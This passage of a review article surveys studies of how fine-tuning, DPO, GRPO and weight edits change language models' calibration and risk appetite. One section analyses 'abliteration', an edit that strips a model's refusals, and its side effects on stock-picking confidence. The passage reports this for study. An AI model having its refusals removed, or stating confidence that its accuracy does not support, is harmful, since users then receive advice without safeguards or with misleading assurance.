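Fine-tuning removed most of the calibration error and improved discrimination. GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE, and only DPO lowered AUROC, although Xie and colleagues write that the two methods "degraded confidence reliability". The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that fine-tuning can improve confidence in such a model, but not what reinforcement learning would do to a well-calibrated one. The DPO result may not be typical, because the worse reply in each pair for the mathematics and trivia questions was an empty string, which teaches the model little about choosing between plausible answers.

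On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the models answered from memory, all three trained versions stayed within 2 points of the starting model's 54.2% accuracy, but their confidence fell. Confidence was the probability of "Yes" when a model was asked whether its answer was correct. Xie and colleagues report it for ten equal groups of answers, and the average over those groups fell from 72% in the starting model to 54% after fine-tuning, 50% after GRPO and 53% after DPO.

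The two methods spread confidence differently across groups of answers, which the averages do not show. After fine-tuning, confidence rose gradually from 12% in the lowest group to 94% in the highest, roughly in step with accuracy. After GRPO, it was nearly all or nothing. A group that was right 44% of the time had an average confidence of 1%, and the next group, right 67% of the time, had 96%. The training data included questions about whether an answer was correct, with a reward for the right verdict. The theory predicts that such a reward pushes each verdict towards complete certainty, either "Yes" or "No". Reinforcement learning removed the intermediate confidence levels, which made the model underconfident about its weaker answers and overconfident about many of its better ones.

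Ma and colleagues also saw ECE fall under GRPO. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, and its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. But accuracy across five sets of test problems also rose, from 49.0% to 60.4%, so the ECE of the model's token probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248. They therefore added a measure that counts only the groups in which confidence exceeds accuracy, and this rose from 0.312 to 0.362. For stated percentages, even this second measure fell, from 0.426 to 0.363, but discrimination got worse, with AUROC dropping from 0.609 to 0.532, barely better than chance. Whether reinforcement learning "causes overconfidence" can therefore depend, even within one training run, on the measure used and on whether confidence is taken from token probabilities or stated percentages.

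Results also depend on when confidence is measured. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one set of mathematics problems by fine-tuning, by reinforcement learning and by on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own solutions and learns to match a stronger model's token probabilities. They first measured confidence just before the model began to reason, using how sharply its probabilities favoured particular next tokens, and checked whether this predicted which problems it would solve. The average AUROC was 0.59 for the starting model, 0.53 after fine-tuning, 0.64 after distillation and 0.32 after reinforcement learning. A value below 0.5 means that the model tended to be more confident about the problems it would fail than about those it would solve.

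The models ranked differently after the reasoning. Li and colleagues had each model solve every problem many times, then took a majority vote among either all its solutions or the tenth in which it was most confident. Restricting the vote to the most confident tenth raised the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered that of the fine-tuned and distilled models by about 5 percentage points each. The reinforcement-learning model's confidence was therefore still informative, but only once it had produced a solution. Two of the four test sets were small collections of competition problems, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

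### Successive checkpoints

A few developers publish a model's weights after each stage of post-training, so researchers can see at which stage a shift occurs. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one such series, from the base model Llama 3.1 8B to the finished Tülu 3. They asked each version 22,267 factual questions and counted an answer as near-certain if its tokens had an average (geometric mean) probability of at least 95%. The last column below shows the share of near-certain answers that were wrong.

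| Stage | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Share of near-certain answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that near-certain errors became almost 14 times as common, but near-certain right answers also became almost four times as common, so part of the new confidence was justified. The last column is a better guide, and it rises at every stage, most steeply during supervised fine-tuning and DPO. However, it overstates the problem because the 95% threshold applies to the average token, not the whole answer. A typical answer had three tokens, so 95% per token gives the whole answer a probability of 0.95³, or 86%. An error rate of 13% among such answers need not be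 severe overconfidence. By this standard, the base model was, if anything, underconfident.

Fine-tuning repaired calibration in the experiment by Xie and colleagues but did not repair it here. The two results are compatible because the training data differed. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on the tasks they later tested and included examples of the model judging its own answers. Tülu 3's fine-tuning data were a broad mixture of requests and replies, and the theory does not imply that matching such a mixture keeps a model calibrated on obscure facts.

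Huang and colleagues also removed the chat template from three instruction-tuned models, and concluded that the weights cause most of the overconfidence. Their error counts support this less well than the MMLU results do. The base Mistral-7B made 63 near-certain errors. The tuned version made 864 with a plain prompt and 1,630 with the template, so the template contributed about half of the increase. For Llama 3 8B the counts were 18, 108 and 637, and the template contributed 85% of the increase. Prompt format seems to matter more when a model writes out an answer than when it picks a letter.

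Another problem with the study's comparison of base and tuned models is that Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52.3% to 41.6% after instruction tuning in the main results but rises on both datasets in the breakdown by dataset. The study's checkpoint series, which each follow a single model, are more dependable.

### Training calibration back in

If training can move confidence away from accuracy, it should also be able to move confidence back. Damani and colleagues made the best-known attempt, proposing a reward equal to correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence. Two other groups have since repeated this training on Qwen3-8B and also trained the model for correctness alone.

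In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models on mathematics and tested them on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions. On mathematics, ECE was 0.145 with the calibration reward and 0.315 with the correctness reward. The calibration reward also raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.82. Accuracy was 65.3% with the calibration reward and 64.2% with the correctness reward.

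Ma and colleagues found a similar gain in calibration but reported that it came with lower accuracy. On one set of 30 competition problems, accuracy was 32.8% under the calibration reward and 40.0% under the correctness reward. Averaged over all five sets, the figures were 56.5% and 57.4% when both models had to state a confidence. The correctness-trained model reached 60.4% only when it did not have to state one, so much of the apparent loss may come from the request for a confidence and not from the reward. Ma and colleagues' method rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, so that neither affects the other. It reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128. In tests by Wang, Luo and colleagues, it did slightly better than the combined reward on mathematics (0.122) and slightly worse on other questions (0.324, compared with 0.312).

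A model with a low ECE on familiar problems may still barely adjust its confidence to difficulty. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested the model trained with the calibration reward on two mathematics sets, MATH-500 and the much harder MinervaMath. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower, so users would have received almost as much assurance on hard problems as on easy ones.

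They trace this to the model's habits before reinforcement learning. Fewer than 5% of its replies stated a confidence below 50%, and reinforcement learning can reward only what a model actually produces. Suppose the model states a particular confidence with probability π, and that this earns u on average, compared with ū for all the confidences it states. The push towards that confidence is then

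π × (u − ū)

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model nearly always states 95%, switching to 60% would reduce the squared error by 0.35², or about 0.12, on average. But if the model states 60% only once in 1,000 replies, that improvement is multiplied by 1/1,000, so the training push toward 60% is about 0.0001. Stating 60% is still best, but the model may take too long to learn it. This may not be the whole explanation, because the standard form of GRPO that they describe divides by the standard deviation, which Bereket and Leskovec found causes overconfidence.

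Wang, Luo and colleagues' remedy is to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning so that it gets used to the whole confidence scale. They sample 50 replies to each question and set each reply's target confidence halfway between the share of replies that were right and the reply's own correctness (1 or 0). If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, right replies get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%, so the average target is 60%. They then use equal numbers of examples for every target value. With this extra step, the ECE of the model trained with the calibration reward fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other questions.

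Such gains are possible without reinforcement learning. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B each question several times and recorded how often the most common answer came up. They converted this consistency into a percentage, using the observed accuracy at each level of consistency. They then fine-tuned the models to state their most common answer with that percentage. GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.05 on MMLU-Pro and from 0.41 to 0.08 on TriviaQA, and AUROC rose on both. Accuracy hardly changed, as one would expect, since the models were learning to repeat answers they already gave.

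The improvement carried over to some new subjects. After training on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia together, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.18 on medical questions and from 0.33 to 0.20 on legal ones. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, its ECE worsened from 0.10 to 0.18, although AUROC improved. The improvement did not carry over to other ways of expressing confidence. A model trained to state percentages got no better at picking which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, and a model trained to pick got no better at stating percentages. Training on both tasks improved both skills in GPT-4.1-mini but only the percentages in Llama.

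Using consistency as the training target may explain the trouble with misconceptions, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) found that this limitation persists even when the target is accuracy. They trained ten open models to predict whether their own answers would be correct. The predictions followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other domains they followed only how concentrated the model's answers were.

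Post-training can make the consistency of a model's answers a worse guide to whether they are correct. When Huang and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models the same questions ten times, 68% of the near-certain errors came back identically. A measure of agreement between repeated answers separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in tuned ones, where 0.5 is chance. If a tuned model's stated confidence reflected its consistency, it would be high for these repeated errors, which are the ones users most need to be warned about.

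### Shifts at nearly constant accuracy

Accuracy changed in most of these experiments, so they don't isolate a change in confidence. On MMLU, accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) both rose for all six pairs. When this happens in an overconfident model, confidence must have risen more than accuracy. This establishes only partial decoupling, since the higher accuracy justifies some of the added confidence.

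The MMLU pairs are weak evidence that accuracy stayed the same. Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B gained only 0.7 and 1.4 points with a plain prompt, but 15 of the 18 accuracy figures are whole multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the test used 285 questions, five for each subject. If so, the gains would amount to two and four questions, and the sampling error would be 2 or 3 points, too large to tell whether accuracy stayed within a 2-point margin.

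Other comparisons come closer. In the table, a "pass" is one run through the training data.

| Comparison | Source | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on Mistral-7B, first to third pass | Huang and colleagues | 47.6% → 46.8% | 0.282 → 0.324 |
| DPO with a limit on certainty, first to tenth pass | Huang and colleagues | 47.6% → 47.6% | 0.279 → 0.363 |
| Before and after correctness-only training, non-mathematics questions | Wang, Luo and colleagues | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.469 → 0.515 |
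| Correctness-only reward against calibration reward, same questions | Wang, Luo and colleagues | 43.9%, 44.0% | 0.515, 0.312 |
| Before and after fine-tuning on the whole confidence scale, mathematics | Wang, Luo and colleagues | 59.3% → 58.5% | 0.344 → 0.142 |

The first row meets the strict definition of a decoupled shift. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, and with 22,267 questions, sampling error could add about 0.8 more, which would still be within the margin. ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and equals it when every group of answers is overconfident. If that was the case here, average confidence rose by about 3 points in two further passes.

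The second row is surprising because Huang and colleagues designed the method to prevent overconfidence. It limits how far DPO can widen the difference between the preferred and the rejected reply. Accuracy did not change with the limit, whereas it fell to 42.9% by the tenth pass under ordinary DPO. The number of near-certain errors dropped from 1,591 to 1,480, so a test that counted only those errors would have shown an improvement. But ECE still rose by 0.084, so the additional calibration error must lie mostly in answers below the 95% threshold.

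The choice of reward can substantially change a model's stated confidence without changing its accuracy. Two copies of one model were equally accurate on questions outside their training subject, but their ECE differed by 0.20 because only one was trained with a reward that included a term for stated confidence. If both were overconfident throughout, the copy trained for correctness alone stated about 95% confidence on average and the other about 75%, while both got 44% right. Training for correctness alone raised the model's confidence by only about 3 points, perhaps because it was already at 92%.

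Models with similar accuracy can also differ in confidence for reasons other than post-training. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* (presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026) compares models weakened in various ways, such as using a smaller model, cutting the reasoning short or damaging part of what the model remembers. Models with similar accuracy often differed sharply in overconfidence. Partial or outdated memory led to much stronger overconfidence than either complete ignorance or answering from supplied documents. A change in confidence at constant accuracy is therefore not enough to identify the cause. The developer may have changed the reward, or the model may now reach the same score by using different knowledge.

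## Before-and-after tests of post-training: risk appetite

Post-training can also change how readily a model recommends a gamble. Researchers compare a model's choices before and after training, ideally with the odds stated, because a gamble is not right or wrong in the way a forecast is. Interest in the question began with a finance paper, *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), which examined whether teaching a model to behave ethically also makes it cautious with money.

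### Fine-tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty

They first asked each of 30 models 180 times whether it was risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, and 100 times how much of an imaginary $10 it would stake on an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it. The models' average stakes ranged from $0.71 to the full $10. They then fine-tuned four copies of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on short example exchanges with a user. Three copies were each trained on about 60 examples of one kind of reply (harmless, helpful or honest), and the fourth was trained on all 178 examples.

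Before tuning, the model called itself risk-loving in 81% of the answers it gave. The copy tuned on all three goals called itself risk-averse in 98%, and its average stake was $1.82, compared with $6.98 before tuning. The single-goal copies staked between $4.62 and $5 and mostly called themselves risk-neutral. The bet's average gain is zero at any stake, so better arithmetic cannot explain the change.

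The latest version, *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), surveys 50 models, starts from a different Mistral model and uses more tasks. Its lottery offers a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing the stake. Its six gambles range from a guaranteed 28 to an equal chance of 2 or 70.

| Average answer | Starting model | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | All three |
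|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls itself risk-averse | 39% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Own rating of willingness to take risks (0–10) | 6.28 | 6.27 | 7.02 | 6.03 | 4.05 |
| Stake in the lottery, out of $10 | 5.65 | 3.62 | 4.71 | 3.77 | 1.05 |
| Choice among six gambles (1 is safest) | 4.50 | 4.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Share in a stock fund rather than bonds (0–10) | 5.84 | 5.40 | 6.92 | 6.26 | 3.49 |

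The 98% figure has risen to 100%, and the single-goal copies now also call themselves risk-averse every time. Their choices only partly match that description. The helpful copy rated its willingness to take risks higher than the starting model did, and the helpful and honest copies both put more money into the stock fund. Only the copy tuned on all three goals became clearly more cautious on every measure.

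The labels are unreliable for untuned models too. The starting Mistral model called itself risk-loving in 61% of its answers in this experiment but in only 4% in the survey of 50 models, even though its other four scores are identical in both. GPT-4 Turbo called itself risk-neutral every time, which the prompt defined as caring only about the average payoff. Someone like that would stake everything or nothing in the lottery, but GPT-4 Turbo staked an average of $4.87.

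Which of those is right depends on how one reads the lottery, so this test is less clean than the fair bet. If the winnings come on top of the returned stake, each dollar staked gains 0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67 = $0.155 on average. If they include the stake, each dollar loses 1 − 0.33 × 2.5 = $0.175 on average, and even a risk-neutral player should stay out. When the endowment rose to $100 or $1,000, the copy tuned on all three goals staked nothing, which could be caution or a sensible response to a losing bet.

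Ouyang and colleagues also instructed the models to be risk-loving. In the 2024 version, the copy tuned on all three goals staked $0.99, even less than without the instruction. But the starting model hardly responded to instructions either, staking $6.16 when told to be risk-loving and $5.52 when told to be risk-averse. The 2025 version gives a better comparison because its starting model did respond, staking $8.76 and $1.78 under the same two instructions. The fully tuned copy staked nothing in either case. When told to be risk-loving, it rated its willingness to take risks at 6.22, almost the starting model's normal level, but its stock allocation rose only from 3.49 to 3.92. The instruction changed how the model described itself much more than what it chose. The tuned copy also picked the second-safest gamble every time, whatever the instruction, so it may have become rigid as well as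 cautious.

The cause of the shift is unclear. The 2024 version suggests that the reward in alignment training may favour safe actions, but this tuning used example replies, not a reward. The experiments also lack a control model tuned on a similar number of ethically neutral examples, which would show whether any brief fine-tuning has this effect. Some of the change may come from damage to the model's general abilities. The fully tuned Mistral model's score fell from 70% to 17% on a small test of recognising sentiment and from 33% to 10% on riddles, though only from 29% to 25% on IQ questions.

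In the latest version, Ouyang and colleagues gave the full tuning to four more models, including GPT-4o. They estimate that a 10% rise in a model's score on ethical questions lowers its risk appetite by 2% to 8%. The estimate uses thousands of answers, but from only five models. Mistral, which started with the lowest ethics score, had one of the largest drops in risk appetite, while GPT-4o, which already scored above 90%, hardly changed. The link is weak among released models, where rank on a public safety leaderboard accounts for only 8% to 9% of the variation in their ranks on the two main risk measures.

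### Forecasts of company investment

A model that has become cautious about gambles might still forecast as well as before, in which case the shift would be decoupled. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on transcripts of S&P 500 companies' earnings calls (managers' discussions of results with investors) from 2015 to 2019. The Mistral models read each transcript in sections and rated how the company planned to change its capital spending over the next year, from "decrease substantially" (−1) to "increase substantially" (+1). The researchers averaged the scores for each of 9,348 transcripts and checked whether the averages predicted the company's actual investment two quarters later, after controlling for its size, cash flow and other characteristics. In the table, the coefficient is the rise in later investment associated with a one-point higher score, and a t-statistic above about 2 means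 that chance is an unlikely explanation.

| Version | Average score | Standard deviation | Coefficient | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.124 | 0.119 | 0.06 | 1.71 |
| Harmless | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.45 | 3.94 |
| Helpful | 0.043 | 0.051 | 0.40 | 4.18 |
| Honest | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.53 | 2.80 |
| All three | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.30 | 1.10 |

Tuning on a single goal improved the predictions, while tuning on all three left no reliable predictive power. The shift towards caution therefore came with a change in competence, so this is not a case of risk appetite changing alone.

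The coefficients exaggerate the differences between the models, because the tuned models' scores vary much less than the starting model's. A one-standard-deviation rise in the score is associated with an increase in investment of 0.007 for the starting model, 0.020 for the harmless copy, 0.021 for the helpful one, 0.014 for the honest one and 0.004 for the fully tuned one. The investment measure averages 0.89, so even the largest increase is about 2% of the average.

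Ouyang and colleagues interpret the fall from 0.124 to 0.001 as excessive caution and warn that such a model could lead firms to invest too little. But almost all of the model's scores were zero, whereas a pessimistic forecaster would give negative scores. Because "no change" and "no information is provided" both count as zero, the model may have stopped extracting forecasts from the text. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the starting model's, so adding a constant would not recover the old forecasts. In a smaller test with 500 transcripts, all five models gave positive scores before the full tuning and scores near zero after it.

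### Choices before and after instruction tuning

Ouyang and colleagues did their own fine-tuning on a small set of examples. Wang and colleagues studied the effects of developers' post-training in six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including two base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Their risk questionnaire is Grable and Lytton's 1999 scale for financial planning. A score of 18 or less counts as low risk tolerance, 23 to 28 as average, and 33 or more as high. The last column of the table comes from the separate lottery test and shows how many of a model's choices the best utility function predicted.

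| Model | Neutral prompt | Aggressive prompt | Cautious prompt | Lottery choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 | 60% |

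Under the neutral prompt, instruction tuning lowered the score by about 2 points for Llama and 4 for Qwen. It changed the responses much more when the prompts asked the models to play aggressive or cautious investors. The gap between the aggressive and cautious scores grew from 10 to 27 points for Llama and from 20 to 29 for Qwen. Some of this may be due to format, since the tuned models got the questions as chat messages and the base models did not. Still, a test with only neutral prompts would have missed most of the change. A user who mentions being nervous about losses could get very different advice after an update that barely affected the model's default answers.

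The questionnaire is a flawed measure of risk appetite. One item offers $1,000 for certain, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000, and gives more points for choosing less likely payoffs. The average payoffs are $1,000, $2,500, $2,500 and $5,000, so a model that maximises the average gets the item's top score for risk tolerance. The score bands also describe people, who have savings to lose, while a model loses nothing when an imaginary investment fails. The model's answers may reflect what people write about money more than the choices it would make as an advisor.

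The lottery test deals with the first problem. Wang and colleagues generated 20,000 pairs of lotteries with stated odds, and in half of the pairs both options had the same average payoff. To fit a utility function, they assumed that a model picks the riskier option R over the safer option S with probability

P(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (EU(R) − EU(S))))

EU is expected utility, and β sets how strongly choices depend on differences in EU. At β = 0 the model picks either option with equal probability, and at a very high β it always picks the one with the higher EU. They tried about ten families of utility function, including straight lines, power curves and prospect theory, in which losses weigh more than equal gains.

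Instruction tuning made the choices more regular. The best function predicted 70% and 75% of choices for the two base models, compared with 94% and 83% for their tuned versions. The model trained to reason step by step had the worst fit. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models with poor fits follow a more complicated pattern. But a model that often answered at random would fit just as badly, and distinguishing between these explanations would require asking the same questions repeatedly. Wang and colleagues also criticise earlier work for interpreting fitted curves without checking the fit.

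### Training towards a chosen risk appetite

Wang and colleagues then tried to give the models a particular risk appetite. They picked six target utility functions and generated the choices that someone with each function would make. Three of the targets came from one family:

u(x) = (x^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), or ln x when γ = 1

A higher γ means more caution. An even chance of $100 or $200 is worth $150 on average. Someone with γ = 1 would swap it for a sure $141, someone with γ = 0.71 would swap it for $144, and a risk-seeker with γ = −5 would want $179.

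Showing the models up to 40 of the target's choices in the prompt made them no better at matching the target's choices on new lotteries. They could act out a description such as "aggressive trader" but could not learn a risk appetite from a list of decisions.

Fine-tuning did work. On new lotteries, the models matched 85% to 98% of the target's choices after DPO and 58% to 97% after supervised fine-tuning. DPO gave the better match in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target. A perfect score wasn't realistic because the target's choices were partly random. In the hardest case, even the true utility function predicted only 94% of them. The reasoning model whose own choices had been hard to predict matched 85% to 95% of the target's choices after DPO. Some of these matches were probably easy, because most utility functions favor an option that pays far more on average.

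The new risk appetite carried over to harder lotteries. With four options instead of two, the DPO models matched 71% to 94% of the target's choices, where guessing would give 25%. It carried over less to areas outside finance. On a questionnaire covering five areas of life, the model with the risk-seeking target (γ = −5) became the most willing to take financial risks, but scores for health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life differed much less between models. The same model also gave the lowest ratings of how risky the activities were. Training on lotteries with stated odds had therefore changed the model's judgements of danger as well as its choices, which makes it even harder to separate belief from taste. The main results do not cover accuracy on factual questions or forecasts after tuning, so they do not show whether this shift was decoupled from accuracy.

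A model can also describe a risk appetite it acquired in training. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice decisions in which it always took the riskier option. The training examples never used the word "risk", yet the model afterwards described itself as risk-seeking. A copy trained on the safer options described itself as cautious. This suggests that asking the model is an easy way to look for a shift in risk appetite. But its answer may not match its behaviour, since Ouyang and colleagues' helpful copy always called itself risk-averse while putting more money into stocks. The results may differ because Betley and colleagues trained directly on risky choices, whereas the Mistral copies learned only from examples of good conduct.

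### Training a model to act on stated stakes

Any fixed risk appetite will suit only some of an advisor's clients. The alternative is to let users state how bad each kind of error would be for them and to train the model to weigh errors accordingly. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) did this with six small models, of up to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families.

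Each case describes a possible event and asks whether to act or hold back. In one, a university must decide whether to offer support to a student who may drop out. Unneeded support costs 100, and missing a dropout costs 1,000. As in the earlier rule for when a model should answer, the two costs set a threshold for the probability p of dropping out, and acting is better when

p ≥ 100 / (100 + 1,000) = 9.1%

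A model that puts the risk at 20% should therefore offer support. Yamin and colleagues first asked for the probability without mentioning costs. In a fresh conversation, they gave the same evidence and the costs, and asked for both a probability and a decision. They repeated this with five pairs of costs and eight ways of presenting them, such as insurance, betting and trading.

Before training, when the models answered without reasoning first, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. Their probabilities also shifted when they saw the stakes, by 0.16 to 0.24 after allowing for random variation, even though the evidence was the same. Asking a small model for a probability alongside its recommendation is therefore a poor way to find out what it believed before it saw the stakes.

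The training examples paired each model's own original probability with the best decision under that probability. They did not use the true outcomes, so the method teaches a model to act consistently with its probabilities but not to make them more accurate. A badly overconfident model could still pass every test.

After this training, the shift in probabilities fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. Every model made fewer contradictory decisions, but 16% to 43% of decisions were still wrong when the costs came in a form unlike any in the training data. New subject areas had almost no effect on decisions, but they made the shift in probabilities two to three times as large. Training the models to work through the calculation before answering brought error rates below 2% for the three strongest models on familiar forms of cost. On unfamiliar forms, three of the six models did worse after this training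 than they had before it, when they were only told to reason step by step.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a model could detect when it had too little information to decide. In half of the cases, they replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Untrained models, answering without reasoning, correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the others. The same models still made the wrong decision in 12% to 27% of the cases that included both costs. Passing those cases to a second model trained only on complete problems gave the best overall results for five of the six models, with 88% to 99% of cases handled correctly from start to finish.

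## Experiments that edit a model's weights or internal signals

Developers use post-training to pursue broad goals through many small updates, so it is hard to tell which changes in confidence they wanted. An edit usually has one narrow purpose, so researchers can measure any other change in behaviour as a side effect. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) measures the side effects of an edit that removes a model's tendency to refuse requests. It uses a stock-picking task that the unedited models never refused, so an edit that affected only refusals should have changed nothing.

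### Side effects of removing refusals

Fafuła runs a simulated fund for the Warsaw Stock Exchange in which language models play analysts, debaters and managers. One role, the research director, reads four analysts' reports and the transcript of a debate, then bets on whether a stock will go up or down. Fafuła stored these inputs for 60 stocks over 18 weeks in 2026 and gave them to the original and edited versions of Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B. Only the model differs in this frozen replay. Each of the four models made every weekly call five times, for 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in all. Each reply also included a confidence between 0 and 1 and one sentence acknowledging the case against the decision.

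The table shows how the edited versions differed from the originals. The intervals treat each week as one observation, because stocks tend to move together.

| Change after the edit | Gemma | 95% interval | Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "up" calls | +12.2 points | 8.5 to 16.0 | +7.4 points | 5.0 to 9.7 |
| Mean confidence (0–1) | −0.008 | −0.010 to −0.006 | +0.109 | 0.097 to 0.120 |
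| Length of the admission, in words | +4.0 | 3.8 to 4.2 | +7.4 | 7.1 to 7.7 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words | −0.95 | −1.11 to −0.80 | −2.17 | −2.25 to −2.09 |
| Concessions ("although", "but") per 100 words | +1.39 | 1.31 to 1.48 | +1.00 | 0.88 to 1.12 |

Both edited models bet on a rise more often than the originals. The 15.4% gain in the index of the 20 largest companies over the period cannot explain the difference, because the original and edited models read the same reports. In weeks when the market fell, the difference was still 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. Since the task states no odds, it is unclear whether the edit changed the models' beliefs or their preferences. Fafuła adds that the models may have become more positive about everything, which only a test outside finance could show.

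The two edited models' confidence moved in opposite directions. Fafuła cites this as evidence against a simple "disinhibition" account, in which the edit removes a restraint on what the original model would otherwise say. If that were right, both edited models should express more confidence, but Gemma's confidence fell. The original models also completed all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

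This counts against the simplest version of the account, but "opposite" overstates the change, since Gemma's average confidence fell by less than one percentage point. The share of its decisions at or below 0.60 rose from 16% to 30%, but a drop from 0.65 to 0.60 in those extra 14% would lower the average by 0.007, nearly the whole change. A model can also hold back by hedging, without refusing anything. The result rules out a uniform rise in confidence, but the two original models may have held back to different degrees.

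The admissions contained fewer words of doubt in both families, even though Gemma's stated number fell and Qwen's rose. Some of the decline may be due to longer admissions. If Gemma's averaged 20 words before the edit, adding four words without any doubt words would lower the rate from 3.68 to 3.07 per 100 words, about two-thirds of the drop to 2.73. Qwen's fall from 3.46 to 1.29 is too large to explain this way. Concessions became more common in both families, and if they also count as doubt, the total rises for Gemma and falls for Qwen.

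No version showed any trading skill. On the largest companies, the edited Gemma gained 0.57% in an average rising week and lost 0.61% in an average falling one, while the original stayed close to zero in both. With 12 rising weeks and 6 falling ones, the edited model gained about 0.18% a week on average, but an even split would have produced a small loss. It had bet more heavily on the market going up. Qwen's confidence rose 11 points with no visible gain in skill, on a task where confidence much above 50% is hard to justify.

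### A failed prediction and two contaminated runs

Fafuła registered three predictions before collecting the data, and only the one about optimism clearly succeeded. The second was that the edit would reduce the share of decisions with a confidence of 0.45 or less. At most 0.2% of decisions in any version had confidence that low, so the share had almost no room to fall. It was zero in both versions of Gemma and fell by 0.15 percentage points in Qwen. Fafuła added the 0.60 cutoff after seeing the data, and at that cutoff Gemma's share rose, contrary to the prediction. The third prediction concerned words of doubt, but Fafuła finalized the word list only after the run, so that result is exploratory.

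An earlier pilot had suggested that the edit removes all signs of doubt, including low confidence ratings. But the pilot's two models were compressed with different tools, and one also had a modified chat template. With uncompressed models and matching software, the finding about ratings reversed for Gemma, and only the loss of doubtful words remained. Five repetitions of the same decision disagreed in 45% of cases in the pilot, compared with 5% to 9% in the later runs.

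An outdated chat template supplied with the edited Gemma caused a second fault, this time in the main study. It wrapped the director's instructions in brackets and turned line breaks into stray symbols. Fafuła found this by comparing the inputs token by token, discarded the run and repeated it with the original template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had already found that chat templates affect confidence, so comparing two published versions of a model without such a check can measure the template's effect.

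### What a near-coin-flip task cannot show

Fafuła chose the task because nobody can reliably predict a stock's direction over one week, so any stable difference between versions of the model must reflect inclination rather than skill. But the study cannot show that accuracy survives the edit on tasks where skill exists, because a model that had lost half its medical knowledge would still get about half of these stock predictions right.

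The other checks on ability do not fill this gap, because they measure format and detail and provide little evidence about judgement. Every version produced a valid reply every time, and Qwen's two versions scored the same on several measures of following instructions. The edited Gemma gave a concrete condition for changing its mind in 85% of replies, down from 95%.

Accuracy on the task itself is also uncertain, despite the 21,600 decisions. If the weekly difference in hit rate between two versions had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average difference over 18 weeks would be 10/√18, or 2.4 points, which is larger than the 2-point margin for a decoupled shift. Fafuła's only economic claim is therefore that no skill is visible.

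The study used one task, one language (Polish), one role and one maker of edits, whose exact procedure is not fully public. It also had no control edit, such as random weight changes of the same size, so we cannot tell whether removing refusals in particular made these models more optimistic or whether any disturbance of the weights would have done so. The best-supported conclusion is that these two edited models behaved differently from their originals in this role.

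### Compression

The pilot's failure makes it worth checking what compression does by itself. Compression, or quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, so that a model needs less memory. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports that 4-bit versions were usually slightly less confident than the originals. Confidence dropped more for some models and question sets, and it did not move together with accuracy.

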